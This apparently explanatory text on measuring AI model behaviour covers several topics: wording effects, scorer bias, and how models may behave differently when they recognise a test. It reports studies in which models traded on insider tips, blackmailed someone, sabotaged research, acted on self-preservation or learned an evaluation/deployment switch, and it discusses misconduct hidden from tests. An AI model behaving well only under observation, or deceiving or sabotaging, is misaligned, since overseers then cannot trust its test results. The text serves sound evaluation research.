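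For conservatives and liberals, the model's correlation was only 0.03. But the two halves of the human sample also correlated at only 0.35, because the groups differed little on these mostly local questions. Without the human figure, a tester might have blamed the model for the whole failure. Some difference between the groups was still detectable, since a version of the model fine-tuned on the 2024 survey reached 0.54 against the full sample, compared with 0.08 for the original.

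These correlations measure whether the model ranked the questions correctly, not whether it got the size of the differences right. They could help a tester choose questions on which two neighbours are likely to differ. To show that a model represents one neighbour better than the other, the tester would also have to check the size of the differences.

### Testing the measure itself

A tester can try a measure on data whose source is known before using it to decide which population a model represents. Researchers who compare models of the mind call this *model recovery*. They generate artificial data from one candidate model, then check whether their method picks that model as the best match.

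Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether 20 vision models could be told apart using a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They fitted each model to about 4.5 million human judgements by adjusting how its internal features were combined. They then generated artificial judgements from one fitted model, refitted all 20 from scratch to some of those judgements, and checked which model best predicted the rest.

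With 100,000 artificial judgements, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still ranked first less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, and one model repeatedly ranked first on data that others had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting human judgements.

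The exact rates apply only to those models and that task, but opinion surveys give testers similar flexibility. Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompt formats for making models answer as a particular group and kept the best one for each question. Cummins tested how well simulated respondents reproduced the correlation between his two scales. He repeatedly split the human sample into random halves, and in 99.7% of splits at least one combination of model and settings matched one half more closely than the other half did. On average, fewer than half of the combinations did so. The combination that did so most often gave the model no demographic information, so its success cannot show that it represented those particular people. A tester should therefore fix the prompt and settings before scoring and use the same procedure for both populations.

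Recovery tests are easy to run on survey data. The tester sets aside some Swedish respondents, treats their answers as if a model had produced them, and scores them against the remaining Swedes and against Norwegians. Repeating this with many random samples from both countries shows how often the measure identifies the correct country.

The individual score can fail this test even with unlimited data. In the divided population from the earlier example, 40% choose 1, 20% choose 3 and 40% choose 5. In a neighbouring population, 80% might choose 3 and 10% each extreme. People from the divided population score 0.62 on average against their own population and 0.66 against the neighbour, so the measure assigns them to the wrong population. With a large enough sample, the distribution score would identify them correctly, because the distance between a population and itself is zero.

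## Errors that more items do not remove

A misfit between a model and the population it is meant to represent survives any number of replies, and so do several errors in tests of models. If a test's average is off by a fixed bias, its typical error is

√(bias² + *s*²/*n*)

Adding items shrinks only the second term, the random error, so the typical error never falls below the bias. With a bias of three percentage points and the *s* of 57 points from Kotawala's example, the typical error is 3.5 points with 1,028 items and 3.0 points with 26,000.

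In an alignment test, such a bias can come from how the tester worded the items, or from the model recognising the test and behaving differently. A test will also miss misconduct that occurs only in situations its items don't create. Scorers add bias too, though it cancels in some comparisons.

### Wording

*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a post by Aithos on the LessWrong forum, measured the effect of wording on a single scenario, in which a model trading shares for a company close to bankruptcy receives an illegal insider tip. The researchers wrote 36 versions that changed names, punctuation or sentence structure, and ran each version 300 times on seven models.

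The GPT and Claude models never traded on the tip. The other four models' rates varied widely with the wording, and three of them went from 0% under some wordings to between 70% and 88% under others. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43.0% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Repeating the original wording in six batches of 300 runs produced a much smaller spread.

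The standard deviation across the four company names that the post lists for Llama is about 21 points. A tester who uses only one name therefore has an uncertainty of about 21 points in the model's average over such names, however many replies they collect. Reducing this uncertainty to three points would take about 49 names.

Some rewritten versions changed more than the wording. One turned a merger into an acquisition by the company, which could affect its share price differently. Changing the company names gives better evidence because the dilemma stays the same. The stable results for GPT and Claude are weak evidence of robustness, since a model's underlying tendency can shift while its measured rate stays at zero.

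Some apparent wording effects come from the scorer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six capability benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program scored the probabilities of the answer options. When a language model read the replies instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. But people who checked a sample of replies found that only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates. Rigid scoring also seems unlikely to explain the insider-trading results, because changing the company name doesn't change the form of the answer.

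A comparison of two nearly identical models needs a second wording of each item, because wording may affect the models differently. Both models answer both versions, and the tester calculates the gap between them for each version. If the new model is three points worse in the original wording and one point better in the other, rewording has moved the gap by four points, which is more than the original gap. These effects partly average out when every item is worded differently, but the effect of an instruction that opens every item does not, so the tester should reword that too.

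The control also helps with published tests. All four models that traded on the tip did so more often with the published wording than on average across the versions. Aithos suggested they may have learned the behaviour from the paper that introduced the scenario, but had not yet tested this. If so, two versions of a model could differ on the published text because only one had been trained on that paper.

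### The same request with different labels

Models often remark that they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) measured how such recognition might affect behaviour. They wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and worded each in two ways. Each wording appeared with three different opening lines, which described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. They collected seven replies to each version, for a total of 840 per model. A Qwen model scored the replies without seeing the opening lines.

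The neutral version shows which label changes the behaviour. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation label, 55.0% under the deployment label and 47.5% with neither label. The 11.8-point gap between evaluation and neutral was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the 4.3-point gap between evaluation and deployment was not (p = 0.14). The table gives the rate under the evaluation label minus that under the deployment label, in percentage points, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

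| Model | Refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +4.3 | −3.6* |
| OLMo-3 before chat and safety training | −10.7* | +5.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −15.0* | +12.1* |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −8.9 | +9.3* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6* | +17.5* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |

Only OLMo-3-Instruct was more careful under the evaluation label. Switching labels would change the gap in harmful replies between it and Llama-3.1-8B by 21 points, so the choice of label could easily determine the result of a close comparison.

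Some results of this pilot study are fragile. OLMo-3-Instruct's rate of harmful replies differed between the two labels on only six requests, the fewest that can reach significance in an exact test, and 29 of its 48 harmful replies came from one request. With Llama Guard as a second scorer, OLMo-3-Instruct still gave fewer harmful replies under the evaluation label, but most of the differences between models were no longer significant. Llama Guard sometimes marked a refusal as unsafe for naming the dangerous topic, so it measured something different from the first scorer. The evaluation label also contained the word "safety", which may have had an effect of its own. Burnat and Davidson used two wordings, which allow a test of whether the label matters more than rewording does, but they left that comparison for a larger study.

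They used the pilot to forecast how many trials each contrast would need for 80% power:

| Contrast | Trials |
|---|---|
| Refusals, evaluation and neutral | 103 |
| Refusals, deployment and neutral | 274 |
| Harmful replies, evaluation and deployment | 439 |
| Refusals, evaluation and deployment | 884 |

They compare these figures with the 480 requests planned for the full study and conclude that the last contrast would lack power. But the figures are numbers of trials, not requests, and each request will have 14 replies per label. In the pilot's analysis by request, which had 20 requests, the 4.3-point gap was 1.29 standard errors from zero. Reaching 2.8 standard errors would take about 20 × (2.8/1.29)², or 94 requests, if the true gap is 4.3 points, so the planned 480 are probably enough.

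*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an analysis of 32,170 runs, found that six models refused 7.5 to 13.0 points more often on prompts labeled as evaluations in a published collection. In the pilot, the difference usually went the other way. However, the labels apply to whole prompts, so the prompts labeled as evaluations may have asked for riskier things.

Two versions of a model can also differ in how often they suspect a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of simulated research tasks when it reasoned first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. If the two behave differently, that could be partly because one suspects a test more often.

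### The non-identifiability argument

Suppose one hypothesis about a model is that it behaves well everywhere, and another is that it behaves well only when something suggests a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural testing may be unable to separate them. His argument has three premises:

1. The tester observes the model on a limited set of inputs.
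2. The model can base its behaviour on cues that accompany testing.
3. Two hypotheses exist that predict the same behaviour on every tested input and different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of a transcript depends on how the tester chooses messages and how the model replies. The tester follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by the third premise the replies have the same probabilities too. Every transcript, and every score calculated from transcripts, is therefore equally likely under both. No rule for choosing between the hypotheses can do better than chance, however many items the test has.

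Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. Over 100,000 test runs, an agent that always avoids lava failed 0.009% of the time, and one that takes shortcuts when guardrails are missing failed 0.008%. In deployment, where half the layouts had no guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4%.

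The first premise is true of any real test, although the tester chooses which inputs to include. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, because accepting it already means accepting that the test cannot separate the hypotheses. The second premise is not strictly necessary for the proof, but it explains how the third could hold even when the test covers ordinary requests.

To show that a language model can satisfy the second premise, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to output one label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new requests. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and usually gave neither label, so a control with reworded announcements would have revealed unusual behavior.

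He offers this model as a reply to the objection that training favours simple, consistent behaviour over a hidden switch. The reply is weak because every training example taught the switch. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

The result does not show that any particular well-behaved model is secretly misaligned, or that the two hypotheses are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro calls testing indispensable and denies that good behaviour implies deception. Passing a test still rules out every hypothesis that predicts failure on its items. The impossibility applies only to a fixed range of tests, so there are still several ways to learn more.

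### Wider inputs, internal evidence and training history

A new input can separate two hypotheses if they predict different behavior on it. In the lava example, a single layout without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the second agent. Similarly, the diffing methods that missed a model's assumption about gender used few prompts that brought it out. More items from the same template will not reveal such differences, but a large enough random sample of real use will. If misconduct occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a case.

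Test inputs can also omit too much of what surrounds the model in deployment. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical services that use identical weights. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two services. In the paper's experiment, instructions to help users check answers greatly improved one model's score for doing so but left another's unchanged. Two models that score the same without such instructions may therefore score differently with them.

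Realistic inputs make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Souly and colleagues built a simulation of Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks from their institute through it. Given a simulated transcript and a real one, the best model tested identified the simulated one only 62% of the time. But scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still seemed more test-like to the models than real use did. None of the four models committed sabotage, but the researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages only when confident it won't be caught.

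Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can depend on being tested, given how well it can recognise tests. In a simpler version, if a model can recognise tests with an accuracy of at most *p*, where 50% is guessing, the rate of any behaviour can differ between test and deployment by at most 2*p* − 1. An accuracy of 62% allows a difference of 24 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below one point, accuracy would have to be below 50.5%, so near-chance recognition gives little reassurance about rare misconduct.

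Evidence from inside the model can help if the two hypotheses involve different computations on the tested inputs. For example, Kaplan's internal readings showed a change that did not appear in his model's answers when it reasoned before answering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes altering two open models' activations to suppress awareness of being tested. If the models had been behaving better because they were aware of the test, the rate of self-preserving behaviour should have risen. It stayed nearly the same in one model and fell in the other. This is some evidence against hidden misconduct in those two models, provided that the intervention did suppress awareness. Internal measures can also mislead, because a detector of test awareness may be responding to the format of test prompts. A trigger that none of the tested inputs activates may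 also leave no sign in the recorded activations.

Training history helps in judging whether a model behaves well only during tests. If two versions differ only in a small set of known data, and nothing in that data rewards good behaviour specifically during tests, this is less likely, but still possible because models sometimes generalise in unexpected ways. If a developer trained a model on cases like the test, a good score is weaker evidence that the model behaves well elsewhere.

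### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's researchers encountered this problem with *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime at an average rate of 22%. They then wrote thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned copies of the model on replies in which it did not misbehave.

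| Training data | Misaligned on honeypots |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, replies that also discuss ethics (about 30 million) | 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million) | 1% |

The honeypots easily separate the first and last of these models. About 30 independent scenarios would be enough, according to the sample-size formula. But training on scenarios similar to the honeypots did not reduce the misalignment found in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

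Another dataset contained only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on it worked as well on the honeypots as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios similar to them, and it produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit. But the advice differed from the honeypot data in quality as well as subject. Claude Sonnet 4 had revised every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution before the training, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using situations unlike the test.

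Results from released models are consistent with the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, though the two models differ in many other ways. When comparing nearly identical models, a tester should ask whether either model's training included cases like the items, and keep some items of a different kind that no developer has trained on.

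### When scorer bias cancels

Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of aligned replies and catches 80% of misaligned ones. A model whose replies are aligned 90% of the time will get a score of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%. If an update lowers the true rate to 86%, the score becomes 84.5%. Both scores are wrong, but the scorer makes the same kinds of error at the same rates for both versions, so the constant part of the bias cancels. The gap still shrinks, from four points to three. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for a score, from which it follows that

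measured gap = (share of aligned replies accepted + share of misaligned replies caught − 1) × true gap

The factor here is 0.75, so detecting the change takes roughly 1.8 times as many items as it would with a perfect scorer.

The bias does not cancel if the update changes how often the scorer errs. Suppose the new version writes more persuasively, and the scorer catches only 60% of its misaligned replies. If the true rate of aligned replies falls from 90% to 88%, the score still rises from 87.5% to 88.4%. Adding items to the test does not correct this error.

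Fiedler found a reversed ranking on biology questions whose correct answers he knew. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two scorers rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. On mathematics questions the models were almost tied, but the scorers still gave Qwen significant leads of 4.6 and 3.8 points.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists an answer's length, its position and the family of the model that wrote it among the features that can sway a scorer. A scorer's preference for its own model family may largely cancel when a developer compares two versions of one model, but not when it compares its model with a competitor's. A preference for long answers cancels only if the update doesn't change answer length. Showing the scorer each pair of answers in both orders controls for position.

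A tester can correct the remaining bias by having people mark a random sample of each model's replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the average difference between the scorer's marks and the human marks from the scorer's overall average. Each model needs its own sample. When Fiedler applied a different correction to the biology results, using one set of error rates for both models, the first scorer's gap in the wrong direction grew from 12.7 points to 33.0.

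This kind of correction replaces the bias with random error, and more human marks reduce that error. But if the scorer disagrees with people on 10% of replies, detecting a two-point gap takes about 3,900 human marks per model, even with unlimited automatic scoring.
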